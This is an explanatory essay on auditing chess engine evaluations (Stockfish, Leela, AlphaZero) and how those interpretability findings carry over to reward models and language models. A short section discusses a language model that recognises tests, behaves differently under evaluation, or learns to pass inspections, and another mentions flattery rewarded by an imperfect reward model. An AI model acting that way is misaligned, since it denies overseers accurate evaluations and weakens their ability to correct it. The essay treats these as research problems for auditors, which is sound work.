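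Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. Its weaker play in Chess960 supports this, but the probe results alone don't establish it. The two sets of positions came from different people, and a probe trained on one set may do worse on the other even if the network represents the theme equally well in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, possibly because they had so little training data.

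A clearer result is that the probes read the themes best in the early layers. In ordinary chess, their accuracy was typically 70–85% in those layers and 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would score 50%. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same decline for material, imbalance and threats in AlphaZero. Either the layers closer to the final answer have used the information and dropped it, or they hold it in a form that the probes can't read.

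### Networks since 2021

Nobody appears to have published the thirteen-term breakdown for a Stockfish network from 2025 or 2026. The Chess960 study is recent but covers a different kind of program. Since Stockfish 14.1, the developers have moved almost entirely to targets from Leela and added inputs for threats and pawn pairs, so the 2021 shares may no longer hold. The threat inputs could make the old threats term easier to read from the network, but the new targets could make the network's scores less like the handcrafted ones.

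Repeating the work would be fairly easy. Stockfish 16 still contains the handcrafted code, so a researcher could use it to compute the terms and take the scores from Stockfish 19. But the result would describe the network only in terms of the old evaluation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) that looking at a machine's knowledge through human knowledge limits what anyone can discover in it.

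## What do methods find that do not start from the old terms?

Some methods need no chess theory. One kind calculates how much each piece on the board adds to the score. These shares always add up to the total, but they partly describe positions other than the one on the board. Another kind looks for recurring patterns in the numbers inside the network. Inside the networks, researchers have found recognisable tactics and evidence that Leela's network calculates future moves, which would be hard to express in a table like Stockfish's thirteen terms.

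### Sharing a score among the pieces

The values that Stockfish got by removing one piece at a time didn't add up to the score. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, used Shapley values instead, adding the pieces one by one to a board with only the two kings and crediting each with the change in the score. A piece's share, φ(i), is its average credit over all possible orders:

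φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of pieces besides the kings, and the sum runs over every set S of pieces that doesn't include piece i. f(S) is the engine's score with only the kings and S on the board. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i.

Spinnato first converts the score s, in centipawns, into a chance of winning, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368s)). A score of +100 becomes 59%. This keeps the huge numbers that engines use for forced checkmates from outweighing everything else.

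In one of the paper's examples, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's move. Stockfish gives White 50%. There are eight boards to score, with or without each of the three pieces besides the kings. The kings alone give 50%, the e3 rook alone 98.0%, the e4 rook alone 98.3% and both rooks 99.7%. The queen alone gives 1.7%, the queen with the e3 rook 28.3%, and the queen with the e4 rook 27.7%. These scores determine the credits, in percentage points, for all six orders of the three pieces.

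| Order of arrival | Rook e3 | Rook e4 | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| e3, e4, queen | +48.0 | +1.7 | −49.7 |
| e3, queen, e4 | +48.0 | +21.7 | −69.7 |
| e4, e3, queen | +1.4 | +48.3 | −49.7 |
| e4, queen, e3 | +22.3 | +48.3 | −70.6 |
| queen, e3, e4 | +26.6 | +21.7 | −48.3 |
| queen, e4, e3 | +22.3 | +26.0 | −48.3 |
| Average | +28.1 | +28.0 | −56.1 |

Every row adds up to zero, because every order starts at 50% with only the kings on the board and ends at 50% with the full position. The averages therefore also add up to zero, apart from rounding. Removing single pieces counts only the credit each piece gets when it arrives last. These credits are +22.3 and +21.7 for the rooks and −49.7 for the queen, which add up to −5.7 even though the position is level.

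Making the shares add up has a drawback. A good part of the e3 rook's 28 points comes from boards where it faces a bare king, and those boards don't show how well it does against the queen. Spinnato warns that a piece's share is not the amount by which the score would change if the piece were removed.

The shares also reflect Stockfish's search as well as the network's evaluation, because Stockfish searched for five seconds on the real position and a tenth of a second on each altered board.

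Many of the results match what a chess teacher would point out. In one endgame, a white rook with open lines gets 56 points, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns gets 32 for its side. The method can also show where two engines disagree, though not why. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish gives White a 91% chance and Leela gives 67%. Stockfish credits White's rook on f6 with 41 points and Black's queen on h8 with 30 for Black, while Leela gives each piece 35.

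The number of boards doubles with every piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings make 16,384 boards, which take roughly five minutes on a laptop. Spinnato calls this about the practical limit. The starting position would need more than a billion boards. Spinnato therefore estimated the shares from at most 10,000 boards. The comparison of Stockfish and Leela involves 16 pieces, or 65,536 boards, so small differences between the engines may come from sampling.

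### Predicting what a piece is worth

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) returned to removing one piece at a time, but on a much larger scale. They had Stockfish 17 search grandmaster positions to depth 20, with and without each piece, and collected about 12 million piece values from each of two sets of games. They then trained networks to predict these values, so that users wouldn't have to rerun the engine for every piece.

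On the set of slow tournament games, a network given only a piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 78 centipawns on average. When Tang and colleagues added a compressed summary of the whole board, the error fell to 65. For two positions with a black bishop on g7, the simpler network values the bishop at 539 centipawns in both. The network with the board summary values it at 453 where it faces a chain of white pawns and 950 where it takes part in an attack.

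An error of 65 centipawns is still large, since removing a pawn typically changed the score by about 150. The summary of the board also left out whose turn it was, which matters in almost every position. And the prediction comes from another network, so a user who wants to know why a bishop is worth 950 must then explain a second opaque number.

Tang and colleagues also worked out a general value for each type of piece, with a pawn as 1.

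| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Values from removals | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The values in this table are a poor guide to trades, such as a queen for a rook and two pawns. Tang and colleagues suspect that the values for rooks and queens are low because of Stockfish's scale, which has followed the chance of winning since version 15.1. Once a player has lost a knight, the game is mostly decided, so losing more material changes the expected result less and less. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, removal values measure how much a piece matters to the result rather than what it is worth in an exchange.

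### Boards that no game produces

Like Stockfish's own removal values, both methods rely on scores for boards the players never reached and often couldn't have reached. This weakness is less serious for single removals, because players do lose pieces for nothing, and similar positions turn up in real games. It is more serious for Shapley values, which give equal weight to every number of remaining pieces, so half the pieces are missing on average.

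Some altered boards are also illegal. If the side to move is already giving check, Spinnato gives the move to the other player. If the engine still rejects the board, Spinnato scores it as a draw, or 50%. Both repairs make the shares depend partly on numbers that have little to do with the original position. Spinnato acknowledges that many of the boards are unreachable, but doesn't test how well Stockfish scores them.

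Endgame tablebases could provide that test for small positions. In the example with two rooks, Stockfish gave White about 28% on the two boards where White has one rook against a queen, an ending that the side with the queen nearly always wins. If both are losses for White, scoring every board by its true result (0, 50 or 100%) changes the shares to +33, +33 and −67. The order of importance stays the same, but the queen's share changes by 11 points.

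The objection is weaker for very lopsided positions. With a queen against a bare king, even a poor evaluation gives a score near 0 or 100%, and a short search confirms it. Errors matter most in unfamiliar positions where the result is in doubt.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Piece shares still describe the board in familiar units. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have. They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's internal numbers. Given pairs of positions with internal numbers z⁺ (concept present) and z⁻ (concept absent), they look for the smallest v that satisfies

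v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every pair

Researchers can label examples of a known concept, such as one of Stockfish's old terms, but not of an unknown one. Schut and colleagues therefore compared the continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones it rejected. They used positions in which a version of AlphaZero rated 75 Elo lower chose a different move, as Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* explains. Such a move probably depended on something the network had learned late in training.

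Two filters then removed most candidates. A concept had to be teachable, meaning another network could learn it from examples, and it had to contain information missing from human games. Schut and colleagues also amplified concepts inside the network to test whether they influence its moves or are merely correlated with them.

The four students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first chose a move in a set of positions and wrote down their thoughts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with the main line and a few variations, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 positions in total, and all four did better in the last phase than in the first.

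The Lichess article questions how much the players learned about the concepts. In one opening position from the study, a natural move is to develop the bishop to e3. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first, provoking Black to attack it with the h-pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move matters several moves later, in a line where White sacrifices material. White has the advantage at the end of this line if Black's pawn is on h6, but Black is much better if it is still on h7. A grandmaster may know the idea of provoking a pawn move and still miss the line that makes it work here. On this view, the players' difficulty was with calculation and involved no new concept.

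The scores don't rule that out. The experiment was small, with four players and a few dozen positions each, and the players may also have picked up a general feel for the moves AlphaZero tends to play. Even if they did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, without names or definitions. An auditor trained this way might predict more of AlphaZero's moves, but couldn't point to a concept's contribution to a score the way a reader of the old table could.

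### Half a million features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to break down the whole computation of BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. BT4 holds 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a part that processes each square separately.

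Any one of these numbers takes part in many unrelated patterns, so reading them individually doesn't get far. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each part of each layer. For the part that processes single squares, the substitute computes

z = Top-30(A x + b), then ŷ = B z + c

where x is what goes into the part and ŷ imitates what comes out. The list z has 16,384 entries, called features, but the substitute keeps only the 30 largest on each square and sets the rest to zero. This forces it to describe every square with a few features, in the hope that each feature will then have a single meaning. A similar substitute for attention also records which other square a feature's information came from.

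To find out what a feature means, Lin and colleagues look at the squares where it is most active, guess a rule and test the rule on other positions. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active.

| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
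| A pawn can capture an enemy piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An enemy rook covers this square along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The queens can be exchanged here | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check will cost a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The enemy queen threatens checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simplest features fit their rules perfectly, but the tactical ones don't. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to rules that are too coarse. The network may have several features for different kinds of mating threat, each covering only some of the cases. That would count in the method's favor, but it would also mean that "threatens checkmate" doesn't quite describe what any one of those features detects.

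Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, also scored how consistently each feature matched a pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the single-square parts averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73, and the network's original units 2.05. So the method's features are easier to interpret than the network's original units.

It is less clear how much of the network this covers. In every layer, the substitutes reproduce more than 60% of the variation in the original part's output. That figure applies to one part at a time, so it doesn't show how well BT4 would play if all the substitutes ran together and their errors accumulated. The published table of rules covers only 21 of the 491,520 features (two sets of 16,384 in each of 15 layers). Lin and colleagues chose these 21 as examples and acknowledge that some other features remain hard to interpret.

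Two of the 21 are active on every square when the network evaluates the position as nearly won or nearly lost. They do well on the rule test, but they only reflect the network's evaluation and don't explain it.

### Switching features off

Rules and ratings show what a feature accompanies. To find out what it does, Lin and colleagues changed features inside the network and recorded how the probabilities of its moves changed. Their main case is a rare failure. White can give checkmate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, yet BT4 slightly prefers a pawn capture on g7. (It finds 99.6% of mates in one.)

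The mate works because White's bishop on d3 also covers h7 and Black's rook on f7 doesn't cover it. Lin and colleagues found a feature for squares that an enemy rook covers and copied its activity onto h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the feature roughly in line with its label.

The pawn on White's g2 has nothing to do with the mate, but it turned out to be part of the failure.

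| | Mate on h7 | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| g2 pawn taken off the board | 91.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| "Own pawn" feature switched off on g2 | 90.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Changing the board and changing the network's internal numbers gave almost the same result. This makes the finding more convincing, because the two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

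The explanation is less secure. Lin and colleagues argue that the network misses the quick win because the pawn makes White's queen and king seem well protected. When they changed the queen-exchange feature that was supposed to carry part of this effect, the mating move gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 from switching off the pawn feature. How the pawn leads to the wrong move is still mostly unknown.

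A good explanation of one move may not help much with another, even in the same position. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 features that most influenced each of BT4's top two moves in a position. On average, only 7% of the features on either list were on both. The thirteen handcrafted terms applied to every position, but the list of relevant features changes from move to move.

### Moves the network works out in advance

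In 2024 Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported that a Leela network looks ahead without any outside search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe these experiments and repeat them on other positions. The positions are puzzles with one clearly best line, in which, for example, White moves, Black replies, and White moves again. The experiments test whether the network already represents White's second move, the third in the line, when it chooses White's first.

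Two of the three tests are interventions. In one, the researchers run the network on a slightly altered board and copy its internal numbers for a single square into the run on the original board. Doing this for the square where the third move will land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the first move. The effect should be small for a square the network ignores. In the other test, they cut just one of the 4,096 connections in one part of one layer, the one that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. This often reduced the probability of the correct move more than cutting all the others together.

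The third test is a probe that predicts the third move from the network's internal numbers. Its accuracy reached 90% on puzzles the network solved. The interventions add evidence that the network uses this information.

These results hold for tactical puzzles that the researchers selected because they are hard to judge without looking ahead. They don't show how often the network looks ahead in quiet positions.

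### A solution found and dropped

Sandmann and colleagues then studied how this network fails. They took its internal numbers after each layer and fed them directly to the part that chooses moves, skipping the later layers. In many puzzles that the full network got wrong, an earlier layer had already favoured the right move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate.

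The look-ahead seemed to work in these puzzles too. The probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one connection had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095. In one puzzle, cutting that connection lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

So something else must have overruled the solution, and the moves themselves suggest what. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they went back to Stockfish 8's handcrafted terms and calculated, for each layer,

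preference for c = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is a term such as king safety. Earlier layers favoured moves that create threats, and later ones increasingly favoured moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

Because this trend is a correlation, they also intervened by shifting the network's internal numbers in the direction that makes it give less weight to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to about 92%. It now solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random shifts of the same kind helped less.

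This supports the idea that a preference for safety causes many of the failures. But the push did more than restore lost solutions, since it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggression, so a more aggressive network would do better on them anyway. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements the preference.

The training targets don't seem to be the source of these mistakes. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move on average. Safe moves are usually good, and the network apparently learned to favor them even in positions where they aren't. In normal play, the search that runs on top of the network often corrects the error, but this takes extra time.

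This limits what an auditor can learn from a discovery inside a network. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have expected the network to play the mate. Sandmann and colleagues started from the network's layers but still needed Stockfish's old terms to describe what they saw, and they warn that the network's concept of safety may not match those terms.

The layers a network relies on can also shift when its input changes. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a rating as one of its inputs. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention units in turn and measured the effect on particular moves. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, with the weights unchanged, the average depth of the units that mattered for a knight fork increased by 0.88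 of a layer. The average depth also increased for quiet moves and blunders, but by less. An auditor who found which units mattered at one setting would therefore have to check again at another, at least in a network like this one.

### What a table of terms would leave out

The layers in which Leela's network looks ahead also feed the part that predicts the result of the game. If they compute that a sacrifice forces mate, that information can affect the prediction. But the intervention experiments measured move probabilities, so the claim that look-ahead also affects the predicted result is only an inference.

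If it does, the score is more than a weighing of features visible on the board. Someone could add a term called "forced mate in two" to the old table, since the position determines whether such a mate exists. But a program would have to search to calculate the term, and the handcrafted evaluation left search to another part of the engine. For example, in the opening position from Schut and colleagues' study, Black's pawn stands on h6 or h7, and which side is better depends on a line several moves long. Terms like space and mobility would probably differ very little between the two cases.

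It is an open question whether Stockfish's own network does anything similar. It is far smaller than Leela's and has only a few layers to compute with. But its training targets come from searches and from Leela, so training rewards whatever helps to predict the next few moves. In Pálsson and Björnsson's examples, the network detected forks and mating attacks before they happened. It may have done so by computing something similar, or it may have only learned which arrangements of pieces tend to come before a fork.

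An intervention could help separate these explanations, and Stockfish's threat inputs make one fairly easy to set up. A researcher could switch off the input for one attack that matters only two moves later and see whether the score changes. But the network would then receive a combination of inputs that no real board produces, so the objection to removing pieces would apply too.

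## Is a chess evaluation like the values of an AI system?

The word "value" can mean the goal of an activity, an estimate of progress toward that goal, or the preferences a system acts on. A chess evaluation and a reward model's score are both estimates, while a language model's tendencies to respond one way rather than another are closer to preferences. Whether a chess evaluation is like an AI system's values therefore depends on which meaning is intended.

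### Goals, estimates and preferences

| Meaning of "value" | In chess | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss | What people want from the system, which nobody has written down in full |
| Estimate | The evaluation, a prediction of the result | A reward model's score for an output |
| Preferences | The moves a program tends to choose | The responses and actions a language model tends to choose |

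The rules of chess fix the goal, and training can't change it. An engine that overrates its chances in a blocked position is wrong about how to win, but it will still play a checkmate if its search finds one.

A chess engine's preferences can differ from the estimate of its winning chances. Leela's network often chose a safe move in puzzles where the search it learns to imitate rated a sacrifice higher. If Joel Benjamin's recollection is right, Deep Blue's team deliberately overvalued a pawn lever to get the machine to play one.

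Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of responses, A and B, for which a rater has chosen the better one. The model gives each response a score, r, and training adjusts its weights until this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with responses in place of players. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore estimates what raters will prefer, whereas a chess evaluation estimates the result of a game, which the rules define.

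Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, so any error in the estimate becomes part of what the training rewards. Stockfish's evaluation never replaces the goal of winning in this way, because Fishtest still counts wins.

A language model also has no separate part that contains its goal. If it flatters its users, the flattery alone doesn't show whether training produced a poor estimate of what helps people or a preference for their approval. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a chess engine, because its goal is separate from its evaluation.

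### From a list of proxies to a trained function

The best argument for the comparison is that developers made a similar trade in both cases. Handcrafted chess evaluations used proxies for winning, such as mobility and king safety. Replacing them with a neural network won more games but made the evaluation harder to inspect. Someone who wants good answers from an AI system could likewise list signs of a good answer, such as accuracy, brevity and politeness. A trained reward model can pick up much more of what raters respond to, but nobody can read its criteria off its weights.

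Both kinds of network also learn from substitutes for the goal, mostly search scores for Stockfish's network and raters' choices for a reward model. Both therefore learn the mistakes in those scores and choices.

The weak point of the comparison is that a language model's learned values didn't replace handcrafted ones. Handcrafted chess evaluations were good enough for engines to beat world champions, and nobody ever wrote a comparable program for judging open-ended answers. Developers do write principles for their models, but these are prose and can't be run to compute a score. Researchers could fit Stockfish's thirteen old terms to its network because the terms already existed as code. An auditor of a language model first has to decide which terms to look for and how to measure them.

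### No final result for human values

Every finished chess game has a result that both players accept, but people often disagree about which of two answers is better, and no later event settles it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. The best-fitting difference in score between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That number correctly describes these raters' preferences, but it doesn't show whether the majority is right, and collecting more of their votes would only make it more precise.

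One reply is that having an agreed result helps chess auditors less than it seems. Matches can't detect a fault that loses half a point in every thousand games, and the excellent results of the Go program KataGo didn't reveal its trouble with rings of stones. But once somebody found that fault, nobody could dispute it, because KataGo lost. An auditor who finds that a reward model prefers blunt answers to tactful ones, however, may have found a fault or only a difference of taste.

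Auditing the values of an AI system is harder than auditing a chess evaluation because there is no agreed result, like a win or a loss, to check findings against. If a method can't find the reasons for a score in chess, lacking that check won't help it elsewhere. A method that works in chess may work only because people could make that check, so it may not work on AI systems.

### A system that can recognise a test

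A chess network gives a position the same score in a test as in a match, because its input contains nothing about who wants the score or why. A language model receives text, which may reveal that someone is testing it. It has also learned from documents that describe how people test AI systems, so it may behave differently in a test than in use.

Testers also missed faults in chess engines, such as the cornered-bishop fault when Fishtest didn't support Chess960. They could catch that kind of fault by adding Chess960 games to their tests. But if an AI system behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, running more tests that it recognises won't help.

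Reading the network's internals might get round this, and chess offers some evidence of how well people can do that. But all of this evidence comes from networks that behave the same whether or not anyone is examining them, so it can't show whether the same methods would work on a system that had learned to pass inspections.

### Search and size

Search corrects many of a chess network's errors. It can reach checkmates and solved endgames, whose results are certain, and work backwards from them. A language model can also reason at length before answering, or write several answers from which a reward model selects one. When a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, this works much like a search that reaches checkmate. But a computer can't check advice on a family quarrel in this way, so the final choice still depends on a learned score.

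Choosing by a learned score can make errors worse. Suppose a language model writes ten equally good answers, and the reward model's scores differ only by random error. The highest score then goes to the answer that the reward model overrates most. A chess search also favors positions that the evaluation overrates, but it considers the opponent's best replies, which often expose the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers involves no such check.

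Large language models are also much larger than chess networks, with hundreds of billions of weights, tens of thousands of times as many as the roughly 10.5 million in Stockfish's 2020 network. This weakens the comparison less than it might seem, because people already couldn't read the reasons for a score in a network of 10.5 million weights. Size mainly adds to the work of auditing, and even for a single Leela network, Lin and colleagues published rules for only a tiny fraction of the features they found.

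Language models may be easier to audit than chess networks in one respect. They learn from human writing and can give reasons for their answers in words, which no chess network can do. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, but auditors can test them.

### Sutton's reading

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton draws a general rule from seventy years of AI research. Researchers like to build their own knowledge into programs, and this helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods, above all search and learning, that can use ever cheaper computing power. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are far too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods a program needs to discover things for itself.

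His chess example is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov with massive search. He says learning played little part in that win, and his essay appeared more than a year before Stockfish adopted a network, so the later record is a new test of his rule. It would fully support the rule only if handcrafted evaluation had levelled off and the networks won without built-in human knowledge.

It doesn't clearly show the first point. Handcrafted Stockfish was still gaining strength in early 2020, and its developers then stopped work on the old evaluation, so nobody knows where it would have levelled off. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Stockfish's training targets no longer come from handcrafted scores, as Sutton would expect. But people still choose the network's inputs, and in 2025 and 2026 they gained Elo by adding more chess knowledge to those inputs.

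Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider, makes a similar objection to the Deep Blue example. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second, but it also had roughly 8,000 evaluation features, many based on expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. Nielsen calls this combination a hybrid. He also complains that a claim about which methods "ultimately" win gives no guidance for the next five or ten years. He guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that in 1997 Deep Blue would have trounced anything built on AlphaZero's approach.

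Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more in fields where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Human values fit that description much better than chess does. If he is right, a handwritten list of values has even less chance of matching a trained function than Stockfish's thirteen terms had.

Sutton's rule is about which methods perform best. His essay doesn't cover whether people should rely on a method they can't inspect.

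### Rudin's reading

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable by design. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

She calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Readable models can also help people improve their data. In a project to predict power failures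 in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reworking the data improved it significantly.

A chess position seems to be the kind of data Rudin has in mind, since pieces and squares are meaningful features. Yet Stockfish's first official network was about 93 Elo stronger than the handcrafted evaluation. This is consistent with her claim, which is only that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often absent. To test whether it is absent in chess, someone would have to make a determined attempt to build a readable evaluation with the data and computing power that the network received. Stockfish's developers made no such attempt after 2020, so we don't know how much of the gap is unavoidable.

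It is also debatable whether the old evaluation was readable by her standard. She writes that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Stockfish had thirteen terms and hundreds of numbers, and it squared the total for king danger.

Rudin's other main argument is that a second model built to explain a black box can't match it perfectly, because otherwise people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, users don't know which 10%. The explanation may also rely on different features from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

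The chess record supports Rudin here. Pálsson and Björnsson's surrogate model fitted the network's scores only loosely, and the small share it gave king safety could easily have misled a reader. It is fair to call this surrogate a summary of predictions, as Rudin proposes for such models.

However, the stakes in chess are low, since a lost game harms nobody. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around tasks like handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error matters little, but that in a high-stakes decision even one error may be too many. Stockfish's developers had good reason to take the extra Elo, but their choice doesn't show what a hospital should do.

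Rudin considers a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The rule would have little effect on language models, because no readable program can do what they do. McGrath and colleagues likewise accept that building a readable model from the start isn't always feasible.

Her weaker proposal is easier to transfer. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The developer of a reward model could publish how often the model picks the response that raters chose, and how often a short checklist does. Stockfish's 60,000-game match in 2020 made this kind of comparison, measuring how much playing strength the engine would lose by keeping the readable evaluation.

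### Do networks arrive at human concepts anyway?

Reading a network would be much easier if it used human concepts without anyone building them in. Wentworth (2021) suggests in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that most abstract concepts people use are "natural". On this view, the parts of a system affect distant things only through a few summary quantities, so a wide range of minds and machines will learn the same summaries. If so, an AI system would contain the concepts people care about, and auditors could hope to find them.

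Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, takes McGrath and colleagues' results as evidence for this hypothesis. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet the researchers could read many familiar concepts from its network. Mini adds in a footnote that the result isn't that surprising, since chess is something of a toy example. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the hypothesis, also lists AlphaZero among the supporting evidence.

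The footnote matters a good deal because a concept like justice may depend on human instincts and history, which an AI system needn't share. By contrast, any strong chess player has to keep track of the pieces, which the rules define and AlphaZero's inputs list. McGrath and colleagues also looked mostly for concepts that people had already named. Even among these, the match with Stockfish's threats term got worse as AlphaZero became stronger.

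Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* cites many similarities between separately trained networks, but also a study in which networks with the same design and training data learned different representations. Some reported similarities may be artefacts of how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examines claims that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, grow more alike as they get larger. It found that wider networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which can raise the best score by chance.

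To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the samples many times, so that images were no longer paired with their own text, and recomputed the scores each time. They then counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually produced. Most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

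Even identical predictions don't guarantee shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers who predict the same data equally but explain it with different internal variables. They prove that the first observer's variable is certain to be a function of the second's only if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the variable is known, the separate parts of the data are independent of each other.
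- Redundancy: each part of the data is enough by itself to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any large portion of the gas is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one portion don't help predict those of another.

Their coin-flip example adapts easily to chess. Suppose two engines play two batches of 1,000 games from the same position. Unless the chances are nearly even, either batch shows which side is better. Any internal variable that fully accounts for the link between the two batches must therefore determine, at least approximately, which side is better. It need not determine king safety, because the results don't show whether White won through an attack or a passed pawn. Two evaluations could predict these results equally well even if only one contained anything like the old king safety term.

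The theorem doesn't imply that concepts will usually differ. Wentworth and Lorell think that people and AI systems share a great many concepts in practice. But *Natural Abstractions* leaves open whether human values are natural abstractions. A system can also represent a value without acting on it.

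## Have the same auditing methods worked on reward models and language models?

Since 2024, researchers have tried methods similar to most of the chess ones on AI systems, and the results often match those from chess. The one clear exception is that reward models built from named scores have lost little or no measured accuracy, whereas the readable evaluation in chess was clearly weaker than the network. But the names of those scores explain less than the names of Stockfish's evaluation terms did.

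### Nineteen named scores

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that is the closest equivalent to the old table of terms. ArmoRM gives each response 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then combines them.

A language model with 8 billion weights turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. For each of the 19 objectives, a weighted sum of those numbers predicts the rating that the response would get. A small second network reads only the prompt and gives each objective a weight, g. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

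R = g1r′1 + g2r′2 + … + g19r′19

Stockfish shifted weight between its middlegame and endgame scores as pieces left the board. ArmoRM similarly shifts weight between objectives depending on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a maths problem.

The r′ in the formula are adjusted scores. Most of the objectives turned out to favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted part of the verbosity score from each one:

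r′ = r − λ × (verbosity score)

They chose λ separately for each objective, so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose a long answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity, and a short one scores 0.7 and 0.2. If λ is 0.5, the adjusted helpfulness scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the short answer now ranks higher.

This restores some of the ability to change one part of a judgement alone, which Stockfish's developers lost when they switched to learned evaluation. But the correction only removes the average correlation between score and length on one dataset, so ArmoRM may still favour long answers to other kinds of prompt. It also lowers the scores of answers that need to be long.

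ArmoRM is built on an existing reward model that outputs a single score, and that model's weights were left unchanged. RewardBench, a standard test, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

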